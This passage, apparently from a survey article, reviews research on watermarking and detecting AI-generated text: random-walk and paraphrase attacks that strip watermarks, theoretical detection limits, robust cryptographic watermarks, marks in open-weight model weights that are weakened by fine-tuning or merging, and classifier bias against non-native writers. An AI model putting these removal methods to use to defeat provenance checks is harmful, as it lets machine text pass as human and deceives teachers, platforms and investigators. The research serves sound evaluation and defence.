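Zhang and colleagues tried the walk on 200-token news texts generated by the open-weight model Llama-2-7B. A small language model replaced short stretches of text, and a second model, trained on human preferences, rejected changes that made the text worse. The average detection score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-list watermark, from 8.2 to 1.5 for a version with one fixed green list, and from 3.5 to 0.7 for the sliding-sequence watermark of Kuditipudi and colleagues.

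GPT-4 then compared the edited texts with the originals on a scale from −1 (original much better) to +1 (edited version much better). The averages were between −0.07 and −0.09, a slight loss in quality, though they include only texts from which the walk had removed the watermark. The small model could not have written texts this good alone, since GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked text in all 40 comparisons with the small model's own writing.

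The researchers stopped the walk once the average p-value rose above 5%, so some of the signal remained. A score of 1.6 is too low to show that a single passage is watermarked, but ten such passages pooled would score 1.6 × √10, or about 5.1. Pooling would fail only if the walk were run to completion.

### How well the assumptions hold

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested both assumptions on three watermarks in text by Llama-3.1-70B. To see whether the walk mixes, they made up to 1,000 word changes, or 100 to 150 rewrites of sentences or whole documents, and then asked language models which of two starting texts each result came from. If the walk had mixed, the models could only have guessed, but they identified the right starting text in all 4,555 tests, after stronger models settled the few cases the first one got wrong.

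The judges were also unreliable. Harel-Canada and colleagues collected human verdicts on 795 edited texts and compared them with the verdicts of automatic judges. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and mistaken approvals) of 77%. Even if only one approved edit in a hundred does damage, a walk of 100 edits has a 63% chance of including at least one damaging edit, though a later edit may overwrite the damage.

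On average, the walks removed the watermark from 26% of texts. Ten volunteers then checked a sample of these and found only about 40% to be as good as the originals, which lowers the success rate to about 10%.

These results weaken the proof more than they weaken its conclusion. Rewriting sentence by sentence removed one of the watermarks from 75% of texts, or 49% after the quality check, although every text could still be traced to its starting point. An edited story can lose the watermark's pattern in its wording while keeping the plot and characters that make it easy to trace. The walk therefore doesn't have to mix completely to remove a watermark.

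The same reasoning limits another objection. Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that an editor could hardly turn *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* in small steps, because the mixtures in between would be bad stories. Acceptable texts may therefore fall into separate groups that the walk can't move between. But the editor only has to find an unmarked text in the same group as the original, and there are probably plenty if the watermark is in the wording.

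The walk takes longer on long texts. If each accepted edit replaces six tokens at random, it takes about (n/6) ln n accepted edits before fewer than one of the n original tokens is left on average. That is about 180 edits for 200 tokens and 2,500 for 2,000 tokens, not counting rejected edits. Harel-Canada and colleagues needed 213 seconds per step to rewrite whole documents, or about six hours for 100 steps. But length alone did not protect the watermark. As Zhang and colleagues lengthened the texts to more than 400 tokens, the watermark score kept rising for unedited texts but levelled off for edited ones.

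Specialised texts are harder to judge, since someone who can't read a contract properly can't tell whether an edit has ruined it. For program code, *Disappearing Ink* (2025) argues that a universal judge is impossible, because no procedure can decide for every program whether it does what the prompt asked. But a student may only need a program that passes the course's tests. The same paper shows that obfuscation, which changes how code reads but not what it does, breaks a common family of code watermarks.

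Zhang and colleagues expect better models to help the editor more than the provider, because those models will judge and edit text better. They also imagine an editor who adds arbitrary conditions to a prompt until only one answer satisfies them all, so the provider has no alternative answers to choose among when embedding a watermark. Harel-Canada and colleagues used judge models from 2024 and earlier, and concede that cheap reasoning models could become accurate enough to guide the walk.

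If a freely available model is as good as the watermarked one, the editor can skip the walk and have that model write a new answer. One rewrite by a recent chatbot can also remove the watermark, as the paraphrasing tests on green-list watermarks showed. The theorem matters most when the watermarked model is far better than any model the editor can run, and a provider might hope that this gap keeps its watermark safe.

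### The limit on detecting human-like text

Sadasivan and colleagues derived a different limit, which depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine writing and does not involve an editor. TV is the largest gap any detector could achieve between the share of machine texts it flags and the share of human texts it flags. It is 0 if the two kinds of writing are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

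A detector's detection rate therefore can't exceed its false-positive rate plus TV. Averaging this ceiling over all false-positive rates gives a limit on the AUC, which Sadasivan and colleagues call AUROC:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

*Who Wrote This?* (2026) states the same limit as an error rate. If humans wrote half of the texts, even the best detector gets at least (1 − TV)/2 of them wrong.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest detection rate at 1% false positives | Lowest possible share of errors |
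|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 25% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% | 5.5% |

Developers train language models to imitate human writing, so the total variation distance (TV) between model text and human text should fall as the models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues found that larger GPT-2 models came closer to the web text they imitated. This evidence is crude because they reduced the vocabulary to five groups of tokens to make the estimate possible, and the models date from 2019. A current chatbot with a recognisable style could be further from human writing than a less capable model.

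The limit mainly affects classifiers, because a watermark deliberately adds a difference that someone with the key can detect. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of marked texts at a theoretical false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000, the total variation distance (TV) under that key must have been at least 0.98, and the formula allows almost perfect detection at that value. Better imitation of human writing therefore does not in itself defeat a watermark, but if a paraphrase removes the added difference, the detector can rely only on style.

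### The reply that more text restores detection

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the formula but object to applying it to a single sample. If a detector has n independent samples from the same source, the TV between the two possible collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. The number of samples required grows roughly with 1/TV², where TV is the single-sample distance, so halving that distance quadruples the number required.

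Suppose machine and human writing differ only in one habit, which appears in 55% of a machine's sentences and 45% of a person's. The total variation distance (TV) for one sentence is then 0.1, and the best possible AUROC is about 0.6. With 80 independent sentences, the AUROC reaches about 0.9. Detecting 90% of machine texts with 1% false positives takes about 320 sentences.

In one experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues gave a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one, and its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. Paraphrasing reduced another classifier's performance by about 15%, but that classifier still did better on longer texts. However, the sentences of an essay depend on each other, and the researchers' extended formula requires more text in that case.

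The two results are compatible, because Sadasivan and colleagues' formula also holds for a collection of texts if TV is measured between whole collections. Like pooled watermark scores, the reply helps a platform with many posts from one account but not a teacher with one essay. It also doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues' theorem, since a completed walk leaves no trace of the key that could accumulate across texts.

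### Proofs that cover limited edits

Zhang and colleagues left open whether a watermark can survive limited editing, and cryptographers have proved that some can. In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir designed a watermark that nobody without the key can notice using realistic computing power, however many answers they request. This is a stricter condition than leaving each answer's probabilities unchanged. According to *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025), the schemes of Aaronson, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, and Kuditipudi and colleagues all fail to meet the stricter condition. Christ, Gunn and Zamir proved that their watermark survives when someone copies the whole answer or a long enough unbroken excerpt.

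Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, added protection against scattered edits. Their method uses a code, a set of bit strings that look random to anyone without the key but that the key holder can recognise even after many bits have changed. For each answer, the software generates a new string from the code and uses it in place of the random numbers used to choose the model's words. The detector estimates the string from the text and checks whether it belongs to the code.

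If the text is long enough and has enough entropy, this watermark survives cropping, random replacement of any fixed share of the text below 50%, and random deletion of any fixed share below 100%. The proof that outsiders can't notice the mark relies on the standard but unproved cryptographic assumption that a large system of yes-or-no equations is hard to solve when some of the given answers are wrong.

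Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* that a two-symbol code can tolerate changes to any fraction of its symbols below one half. With q symbols the limit is 1 − 1/q, or three quarters for four symbols. An editor who replaces every symbol at random will leave a fraction 1/q unchanged by chance, and the edited text contains no information about the original. Suitable codes exist for any fraction below the limit. The proof doesn't need a judge of quality or a random walk, but it covers only watermarks that work like such a code.

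Real editors also insert words and choose where to make their changes. An insertion shifts everything after it, so the detector compares the wrong positions. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) describes a watermark that survives a fixed share of insertions, deletions and replacements, even if an adversary chooses them. The scheme needs a large set of symbols and therefore text with more entropy.

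*High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) achieves this with only two symbols, but the number of edits it tolerates grows more slowly than the length n, as n^(1−c) for some c between 0 and 1. If c is one half, it tolerates roughly 100 edits in 10,000 symbols (1%) but only 1,000 in a million (0.1%). The paper also describes a 2025 code that tolerates a fixed share of edits with two symbols, but that code relies on a less established assumption and works only if the encoding key stays secret.

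Fairoze and colleagues prove that their publicly checkable signature can still be detected after any editing that leaves one unbroken run of roughly 2,000 to 4,000 tokens unchanged. The guarantee does not cover text in which an editor has changed one word on every page.

| Watermark | Editing that the proof covers |
|---|---|
| Undetectable watermark (Christ, Gunn and Zamir) | copying the whole answer or a long unbroken excerpt |
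| Pseudorandom code (Christ and Gunn) | cropping, and random replacements or deletions up to a fixed share |
| Large-alphabet code (*Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*) | any insertions, deletions and replacements up to a fixed share |
| Two-symbol code (Huang and colleagues) | any insertions, deletions and replacements up to a share that shrinks with length |
| Embedded signature (Fairoze and colleagues) | any changes outside one long unbroken run |

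None of these proofs covers a model that rewords the whole text. Such a rewrite is not random, can change more than the permitted share of tokens, and rarely leaves thousands of consecutive tokens unchanged. The guarantees also apply only to long enough texts, so they don't establish how often a detector would find the mark in a 200-token email.

According to *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025), a more robust public watermark would need an ordinary signature, a way to turn a text into a short code that permitted edits leave unchanged, and a second watermark with room for both the code and its signature. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, by Christ, Gunn and colleagues, instead assumes that the editor is uncertain what high-quality text looks like, because otherwise the theorem of Zhang and colleagues would apply.

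Francati and colleagues expect that going much further will require using the meaning or structure of a text. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) marks the meaning of the finished answer and leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged. Even if such a mark survives rewording, an editor might still remove it by moving to an equally good answer with a different meaning, which the random walk allows.

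### What a legislator can infer

A law can reasonably require a watermark to survive limited editing if the law specifies the kind and amount of editing, the length of the text and the false-positive rate. The proofs show that such guarantees are possible in principle, but a regulator would still have to test whether a particular product meets them on texts of ordinary length.

If the two assumptions hold, a law can't reasonably require a watermark to survive every edit that preserves the text's quality. It also can't reasonably require a watermark to survive every edit that preserves the meaning, for all prompts. When the prompt asks for a translation of a letter, a good answer has to keep the letter's meaning, so edits that preserve quality also preserve meaning, and the theorem applies. When the prompt leaves the content open, such as a request for a short story, the theorem doesn't rule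 out a watermark in the meaning that survives every rewording.

Harel-Canada and colleagues showed that one slow method often failed with the judges of the time. An editor can choose any method and use better models each year, so their tests don't make the broader requirement any safer. Zhang and colleagues still consider weak watermarks useful for keeping machine-written text out of training data and for making cheating less convenient. For disinformation, they argue that it often matters more to verify where a text came from than whether an AI wrote it.

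## Watermarks in open-weight models

The software that picks each token adds the watermarks of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which are not part of the model's weights. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains that someone who downloads a model also chooses that software and can leave out the watermarking step. The text then has no watermark to remove.

People can also use an open-weight model to paraphrase watermarked text from another provider. In tests by Kim and colleagues, one such paraphrase usually hid the watermark from the detector.

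Researchers have therefore tried to put the mark into the weights, which Puccetti calls structural marking and recommends for open-weight models despite its weaknesses.

### Random noise in the last layer

In 2024, Christ and colleagues proposed a watermark that changes the biases in a model's last layer. A bias is a fixed number that some models add to a token's score, whatever the text so far, and each token in the vocabulary has its own. The developer adds a small random amount to every bias, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation ε, and keeps the list of these amounts as the key. A bias works like the green-list bonus, so adding 0.5 multiplies a token's weight by about 1.65 every time the model chooses a token.

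The detector adds up the secret amounts for each distinct token in a text. In text written without the key, positive and negative amounts cancel out on average. The marked model uses tokens with positive amounts more often, so its texts have a higher total.

Christ and colleagues tested this on two small models, OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B, with answers of about 300 tokens. With ε at 0.5 or more, the detector found at least 80% of the marked answers from OPT-1.3B, at a false-positive rate of at most 5%. To simulate removal of the watermark, they added further noise to the biases, up to five times as large as the mark. A second language model rated the quality of unmarked answers at about 60 out of 100, and rated the noised model's answers at 0 once the noise had reduced detection to 50%.

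An attacker adding blind noise doesn't know which biases the developer raised and which it lowered, so nearly all of the noise damages the text without cancelling the mark. For a vocabulary of n tokens, the attacker's change has to be about √(n/log n) times as large as the developer's, which is several dozen times for 50,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors. The guarantee is weaker for short texts. With ε = 0.3, it means little for texts with fewer than about 125 different tokens, and most of the test answers had fewer than 100.

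The proof assumes that the attacker changes only the biases and is uncertain about their original values. But *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) points out that no prominent open-weight model has biases in its last layer. A developer would have to add them for the watermark, so an attacker would know that the original values were zero and could remove the biases to restore the unmarked model with no loss of quality. The fall from 60 to 0 therefore measures the damage from adding noise without knowing the original values, which an attacker wouldn't need to do on a typical current model.

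### A mark that follows the router

Many large models are now mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them to process each token. In the scheme of te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, the mark sits in only three experts:

1. A secret seed picks a green list containing a quarter of the vocabulary, and one expert in each of three late layers.
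2. The developer trains only those three experts. Where the router picks one of them, the model learns to favour green tokens for the next word. Elsewhere, it learns to write as before.
3. To check a text, the developer runs it through its own copy of the marked model. The router makes the same choices for the same text, apart from small rounding differences, so the developer can see where the three experts acted and count the green tokens that follow.
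4. The developer compares this count with the number of green tokens the unmarked model would be expected to write at the same positions.

If H is the count and μ is the probability that the unmarked model gives to green tokens at a position, the score is

(H − Σμ) / √(Σμ(1 − μ)).

In OLMoE, one of the models tested, at least one of the three experts acts on about 37% of tokens, so a 300-token text has about 110 positions to check. If μ is 0.25 at each position, the expected number of green tokens is 27.5, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and finding 45 would give a score of 3.9.

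Across eight models, the detector found an average of 92.5% of watermarked 300-token texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. It found only about half of the 100-token texts. The models' accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 0.4 percentage points.

The false-positive rate depends heavily on how the developer sets the threshold. For OLMoE, a threshold based only on the unwatermarked model's writing would have flagged 4.7% of human texts. The researchers therefore calculated a threshold for each of four kinds of unwatermarked text, including human writing and text from another model family, and used the strictest. Even that threshold flagged up to 5.5% of unwatermarked texts when the model writing them always chose its most likely next token.

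Te Lintelo and colleagues had the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct paraphrase the texts. Detection fell from 95.3% to 34.9% for OLMoE and from 91.6% to 57.0% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The detector flagged at most 1.1% of unwatermarked texts that had gone through the same paraphraser, so most of the remaining detections reflect a real signal. Paraphrasing replaces green tokens and also changes the router's choices, so the developer looks for green tokens in the wrong places.

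A mark tied to the meaning of the text survives paraphrasing better. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) alters the model's last layer so that the meaning of the preceding text determines which of several green lists the model favours. A reworded passage tends to lead to the same lists. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector still identified 90.7% of paraphrased 200-token texts from Llama-2-7B and 79.1% from Mistral-7B. It works by comparing the text's probability under the marked and unmarked models, but the typical score for unmarked text varies with its source. The paper sets the threshold on human-written web text, so the true false-positive rate could be higher for other writing, as it was for OLMoE.

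Both methods require the developer to keep the unmarked weights secret, because anyone with both versions could compare them and find the mark. Te Lintelo and colleagues designed their method for stolen models, where the owner still has the only unmarked copy. A developer can also keep the unmarked weights secret when it releases a new open-weight model, but it can't add such a mark to a model that is already public.

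A positive result is weaker evidence of who is responsible for a text when the model is open-weight than when it is a hosted service. Gloaguen and colleagues consider forgery a minor issue for open-weight models, because anyone who has the marked model can get it to write harmful text directly. The flagged text may also come from a different model. When te Lintelo and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on text from the marked models, the detector flagged about 80% of its output.

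### Compression, merging and fine-tuning

People often modify an open-weight model before using it. They may compress it by storing the weights less precisely so that it fits on a smaller computer, merge it with another model by combining their weights, or fine-tune it by training it further on their own text. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) report in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* that people have shared more than 40,000 merged models on the website Hugging Face. Most of these people probably aren't trying to remove a watermark, but they may do so anyway.

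The table gives detection rates before and after such changes. The studies used different models, texts and amounts of training, so these rates cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Study | False-positive rate | Unmodified | Compressed to 4 bits | Merged equally with the unmarked model | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues, five marks | 5% | 81–99% | 77–100% | 15–93% | 9–48% |
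| Xue and colleagues | 1% | 92% | 79–91% | 28% | 17% |
| Scharff and colleagues | 1% | 98.7% | – | – | 35–52% |
| te Lintelo and colleagues | 1% | 92–95% | 86–90% | – | 60–66% |
| Bakshi and colleagues | 1% | 99.8–100% | 100% | – | 70% |

Compressing a model does little harm to its watermark because compression is meant to leave the model's output almost unchanged. Merging the model with its unmarked version weakens most marks considerably. The 93% in the first row is for the noise mark of Christ and colleagues, which a user can switch off.

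Fine-tuning is the most serious problem because it is common and damaging. Gloaguen and colleagues found that 500 training steps on ordinary web text reduced the detection rate of all five watermarks they tested to below 50%. The lowest rate, 9%, was barely above the detector's 5% false-positive rate. Xue and colleagues traced the loss to the training text, since ordinary writing contains many tokens that the watermark makes less likely, and learning to predict them undoes that bias. When they fine-tuned on watermarked text instead, the watermark survived.

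The mixture-of-experts mark did relatively well partly because it was tested with a gentler kind of fine-tuning, which trains small additions to the weights instead of all the weights. After 500 steps of this kind of fine-tuning, Gloaguen and colleagues still detected four of their five marks in 72–94% of texts, compared with 24–48% after full fine-tuning. But when the same gentler method was used on both marks, detection of the mixture-of-experts mark, placed in three experts, stayed above 60%, while detection of a green-list mark trained into all the weights fell below 19%.

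Fine-tuning removes a watermark fastest from the kind of text the model is being tuned to write. After Scharff and colleagues fine-tuned a watermarked model on German, they detected 35% of its English texts but only 14% of its German ones. After Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned theirs to follow instructions, they still detected all of its continuations of news-style text but only 70% of its answers to instructions. For three other methods, detection on such answers ranged from 9% to 71%. A test on news text can therefore make a watermark look intact when it has largely disappeared from the text people use the model to write.

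Scharff and colleagues found a way to protect a mark against merging. At each training step, they temporarily average the marked model with the unmarked one and adjust the marked model so that the average would also produce marked text. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on German and another on mathematics, and merged the two in equal parts. They detected 72.5% of the merged model's German texts, compared with 26.0% without the protective training. The training did not protect the mark against fine-tuning itself. They detected 34% of the German copy's English texts with the training and 35% without it.

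### Unmarked models and the default service

Puccetti notes that fine-tuning takes powerful hardware, which an average user may not have. But one person can fine-tune a model and share the result with everyone else. In early 2025, Gloaguen and colleagues counted almost 200,000 models on Hugging Face, with more than 200 million downloads.

Someone who wants unmarked text can use one of the many open-weight models that never had a watermark. A law can require developers to watermark future releases, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Switching to an unmarked model doesn't necessarily mean a large loss of quality. In July 2026, Scharff and colleagues described open-weight models as close to the state of the art, citing Qwen3.5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2.5. A model slightly behind the best is good enough for a school essay or a fake product review. A rule that only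 some providers follow therefore leaves an easy alternative for anyone who doesn't want their text marked.

Supporters of watermarking can reply that most people stick with a well-known chatbot, copy its answer and don't think about watermarks. Puccetti lists ChatGPT as the most widely used chat service, ahead of competitors that include Claude and Gemini, and all three providers now watermark at least some of their text. But he gives no usage figures, so his list doesn't show how much machine-written text comes from these services. People can also use an open-weight model without knowing it, when the developer of their writing app has chosen one.

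People could switch products if watermarks began to have consequences. Some ChatGPT users said they would in the 2023 survey that Willison quoted, though people often stay with a familiar product despite such intentions. Staying with the default also doesn't guarantee a watermark, since OpenAI mostly limits its watermark to the European Union.

The argument from default use works best where people have no strong reason to avoid detection. A company that wants to keep machine-written text out of its training data benefits from every marked text it filters out, even if it misses the rest. Fraud investigators benefit less, because the people they are looking for have the most reason to switch to a model that doesn't mark its text. Suppose that 95% of all machine-written text comes from services that mark it, but only 20% of machine-written text meant to deceive does. A detector that never missed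 a mark would still miss 80% of the deceptive texts.

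## Non-native writers flagged by classifiers: the TOEFL essay study and its successors

When a model leaves no mark on its text, a teacher or editor who suspects machine writing may turn to a classifier such as GPTZero, Pangram or Turnitin. Because classifiers judge style, they can mistake a person's writing for a machine's if the styles are similar. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) reported that seven classifiers labeled most of the second-language essays tested as machine-written.

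### Ninety-one TOEFL essays

The researchers took 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, from a Chinese educational forum. They compared these with 88 essays by American eighth-graders, who are about 13 years old. All seven detectors were widely used at the time, and one was an early version of GPTZero.

The seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays. All seven flagged the same 18, so a teacher who acted only on unanimous results would still have wrongly accused about one in five of these writers.

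Liang and colleagues traced the errors to perplexity, which many classifiers of the time relied on. Perplexity measures how hard a language model finds it to predict a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each of the T tokens. Suppose three words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The perplexity is 4, as if the model had faced four equally likely words each time. If the writer replaces the last word with one that has a probability of 1/1,000, the perplexity rises to 20.

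Machine text tends to have low perplexity, but so does the writing of people with a limited English vocabulary and simple grammar, because they also choose likely words. The 18 TOEFL essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the other 73.

To test this explanation, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The average false-positive rate fell from 61.2% to 11.8%, and only one essay still set off all seven detectors. They then had ChatGPT simplify the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, and the rate rose from 5.2% to 56.7%.

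The detectors flagged the TOEFL essays less often after ChatGPT had rewritten them, although a working detector should have flagged them more often because ChatGPT had chosen some of the words. The same weakness let machine-written text through. The detectors caught all 31 admissions essays written by ChatGPT, but only 13% after ChatGPT had rewritten them in "literary language". However, ChatGPT may have changed more than the vocabulary, so the experiment doesn't prove that word choice alone caused the errors.

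Liang and colleagues also examined 1,574 accepted papers from a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline fell two months before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity, even among papers with similar review scores. The difference was barely statistically significant, and an author's country only roughly indicates their first language.

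### Objections and larger samples

With 91 essays, chance could move one detector's rate by about 10 percentage points either way, which is far too little to explain the gap between 61% and 5%. Generalising from this small sample is a bigger problem, because all the essays came from one exam and one website.

The two groups differed in more than language. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian texts, argues that part of such a gap may come from the conditions in which a group usually writes. It suggests that a rigid format might make human prose look machine-like. If so, native speakers who sat the same exam would have been at risk too.

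Length is another possible cause. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, report Turnitin's reply that its detector showed a significant gap between native and non-native writers only on texts under 300 words, which is below the minimum it recommends. The detectors were also already dated at the time of the TOEFL study. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that most of them used GPT-2, a model from 2019, to measure perplexity.

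Comparing people who took the same test removes the difference in conditions. Jiang, a researcher at ETS, the organisation that runs the TOEFL, did this with essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test that both native and non-native speakers take. She and her colleagues built their own detectors, which identified ChatGPT's essays with nearly 100% accuracy and showed no bias against non-native speakers. This shows that the bias is avoidable. But detecting AI-written text is easier in essays from one exam than in the many kinds of text commercial products must handle, so the result doesn't show that the products schools buy are unbiased.

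In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) ran 16 publicly available detectors on 41,743 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12, of whom 10,664 were English learners. Most detectors flagged learners more often, usually by a small margin. For four detectors, learner status had a statistically significant effect that the researchers considered large enough to be meaningful.

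Two of those four were worse than guessing at telling machine essays from human ones, so their errors are little evidence about detectors anyone should use. The most accurate of the 16, Desklib, gave learners and other pupils almost identical average scores. Stowe (2026) notes in *Is AI Text Detection Biased?* that better detectors tended to be less biased.

The analysis by Stowe and colleagues may understate the problem. They adjusted for length and perplexity to separate the effect of being a learner from other causes of error. But if learners' essays are flagged because they are predictable, adjusting for predictability removes part of the bias that Liang and colleagues described. A wrongly accused learner is no better off if a native speaker with equally plain prose would also have been accused.

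*Who Writes What* (2025) tested mostly open-source detectors on essays by learners of English, most of them Asian, and found that the writers' proficiency and language environment also affected the accuracy of nearly all the detectors. An average error rate for non-native writers can therefore understate the rate for beginners.

### Editing by people

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested whether professional editing protects non-native writers from being flagged, as it should if limited vocabulary were the whole explanation. The study compared 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers with versions edited by native speakers at Wordvice, an editing company where one of the researchers works. The table shows results for 5 of the 13 open detectors they tested, on manuscripts from 2018 to 2022.

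| Detector | False positives before editing | False positives after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100% | 100% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The same edits helped writers with one detector and hurt them with others. Park and colleagues suggest that correcting a text can make its wording more predictable, which raises its score on detectors that measure predictability. Learners tend to use common words, which are easy for a language model to predict, but their mistakes are harder to predict, so fixing the mistakes may make the prose look more like a machine's.

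The extreme rates should be read with some caution. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and used the same threshold of 0.5 for all of them. A rate of 100% may mean only that 0.5 was a bad threshold for that detector. The study also had no machine-written texts for comparison, so a rate of 0% doesn't show that the detector could detect them. The changes after editing are more reliable than the rates, but they apply to open detectors, not commercial ones.

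### Commercial detectors since 2025

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, University of Chicago economists Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested newer commercial detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés. At a threshold of 0.5, false-positive rates were 0% for Pangram, 0.1% for OriginalityAI and 0.7% for GPTZero. RoBERTa, an open detector trained on text from GPT-2, flagged 95% of the human passages.

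The detectors still caught most machine-written passages at the threshold that gave these low false-positive rates. Pangram missed between 1.3% and 2.7%, depending on the model that wrote them, GPTZero missed between 0.3% and 2.9%, and OriginalityAI missed up to 37%. On passages under 50 words, with thresholds chosen to suit each detector, Pangram's false-positive rate reached 2.5% for restaurant reviews and GPTZero's reached 3.3%.

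Jabarian and Imas answer the objection that the 2023 detectors were out of date, but they did not break down their results by the writers' language background. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, also did not set out to compare such groups when it tested detectors on human writing. According to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*, Pangram and Originality reliably recognised the human texts, while some other detectors failed on every one.

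The best independent evidence on the language gap comes from applications to a US master's programme in public policy. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, analysed 7,462 applications from 2020 to 2025, each with at least five essays of roughly 250 to 500 words. Applicants in the first three years wrote their essays no later than a day after ChatGPT's release, so almost any flag in those years was an error.

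GPTZero 3.9 wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of those early applicants, and Pangram 3.1 did so for 0.3%. Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher rate among international applicants or among people who had submitted scores from TOEFL or IELTS, another English test. GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its software, though they also checked its results against Pangram's.

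Error rates this low make a small gap hard to detect. Over the six years, 1,580 applicants submitted language-test scores. If half of them applied before ChatGPT, a rate of 0.8% means about six wrongly flagged people, and a doubling of that rate could have gone unnoticed. A gap close to the size of the one in the TOEFL study would have been clear. These applicants were also strong enough in English to apply to a competitive programme and had time to revise, so the result may not hold for a beginner's classroom essay.

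Isley and colleagues got these low rates by counting GPTZero's "AI" label only when the software reported high confidence and ignoring its "mixed" label, which means partly human and partly machine. When they also counted "mixed" labels and lower-confidence "AI" labels, the false-positive rate per essay rose about tenfold. A school that treats "mixed" as proof of cheating is using a much less reliable test than the one that produced the low rates.

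By 2025, GPTZero was flagging 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. If its false-positive rates for the two groups are still about equal, most of this difference reflects greater use of AI by international applicants. A teacher who sees only the flags can't tell whether such a difference comes from AI use or false positives. In 2023, The Markup described an instructor, Hahn, who noticed that Turnitin flagged his international students far more often. In one case, it flagged most of a paper that he had watched a student develop from an outline through several drafts. That case is good evidence of an error, but some of the other students flagged in his classes may have used AI.

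### What the vendors claim

The companies report even smaller gaps. Adamson reported Turnitin's result in 2023 in *Turnitin's AI detector shows no statistically significant bias against English Language Learners*. In November 2026, GPTZero published the comparison below, which covers human texts of at least 300 words from three collections of student and learner writing. Each company ran its own test, and GPTZero took its rivals' figures from a post by Pangram.

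| Detector | Non-native writers wrongly flagged | Native writers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Turnitin, 2023 | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Pangram, 2026 | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| GPTZero 5.0, 2026 | 0% of 5,527 texts | 0% of 4,097 texts |

GPTZero also reports no errors on the 91 TOEFL essays. That result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. The essays have also been public since 2023, so any developer can check a new model against them before release. Zero errors in 5,527 texts is much stronger evidence, because it makes a true rate above about 0.05% unlikely for that kind of writing. But Isley and colleagues tested version 3.9, so the figures for version 5.0 are supported only by the company's own reports.

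Vendor and independent tests both indicate that, as of late 2026, Pangram and GPTZero show little or no gap in false positives between native and non-native writers on unassisted English essays of a few hundred words. There is much less independent evidence for Turnitin. These results don't extend to free or open detectors, some of which still flag most human writing as AI-generated, and a school that picks one because it costs nothing may get results as bad as those of 2023.

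*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) argues that watermark detectors avoid the bias against non-native writers because their test does not depend on how a person writes.

### Dialects and autistic writers

There is far less evidence about people who grew up speaking a different variety of English. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025), by researchers at Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly, tested four open detectors on texts that included African American English and Singaporean English. Two of the detectors, Desklib and RADAR, performed worse on both varieties than on school essays. But they also performed worse on messages in standard American English than on the essays, so the cause may be short, informal writing rather than dialect. The paper's precision and recall figures don't give a clear false-positive rate for either variety.

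None of these studies gives a separate rate for Indian or Nigerian English, and only direct testing could establish one. The results for learners aren't a substitute, because many Indians and Nigerians have used English since childhood and have a large vocabulary. Their writing may be less predictable to a model trained mostly on American text, which would make a perplexity-based detector less likely to flag it. It may also share formal habits with chatbots, which would make a newer detector more likely to flag it.

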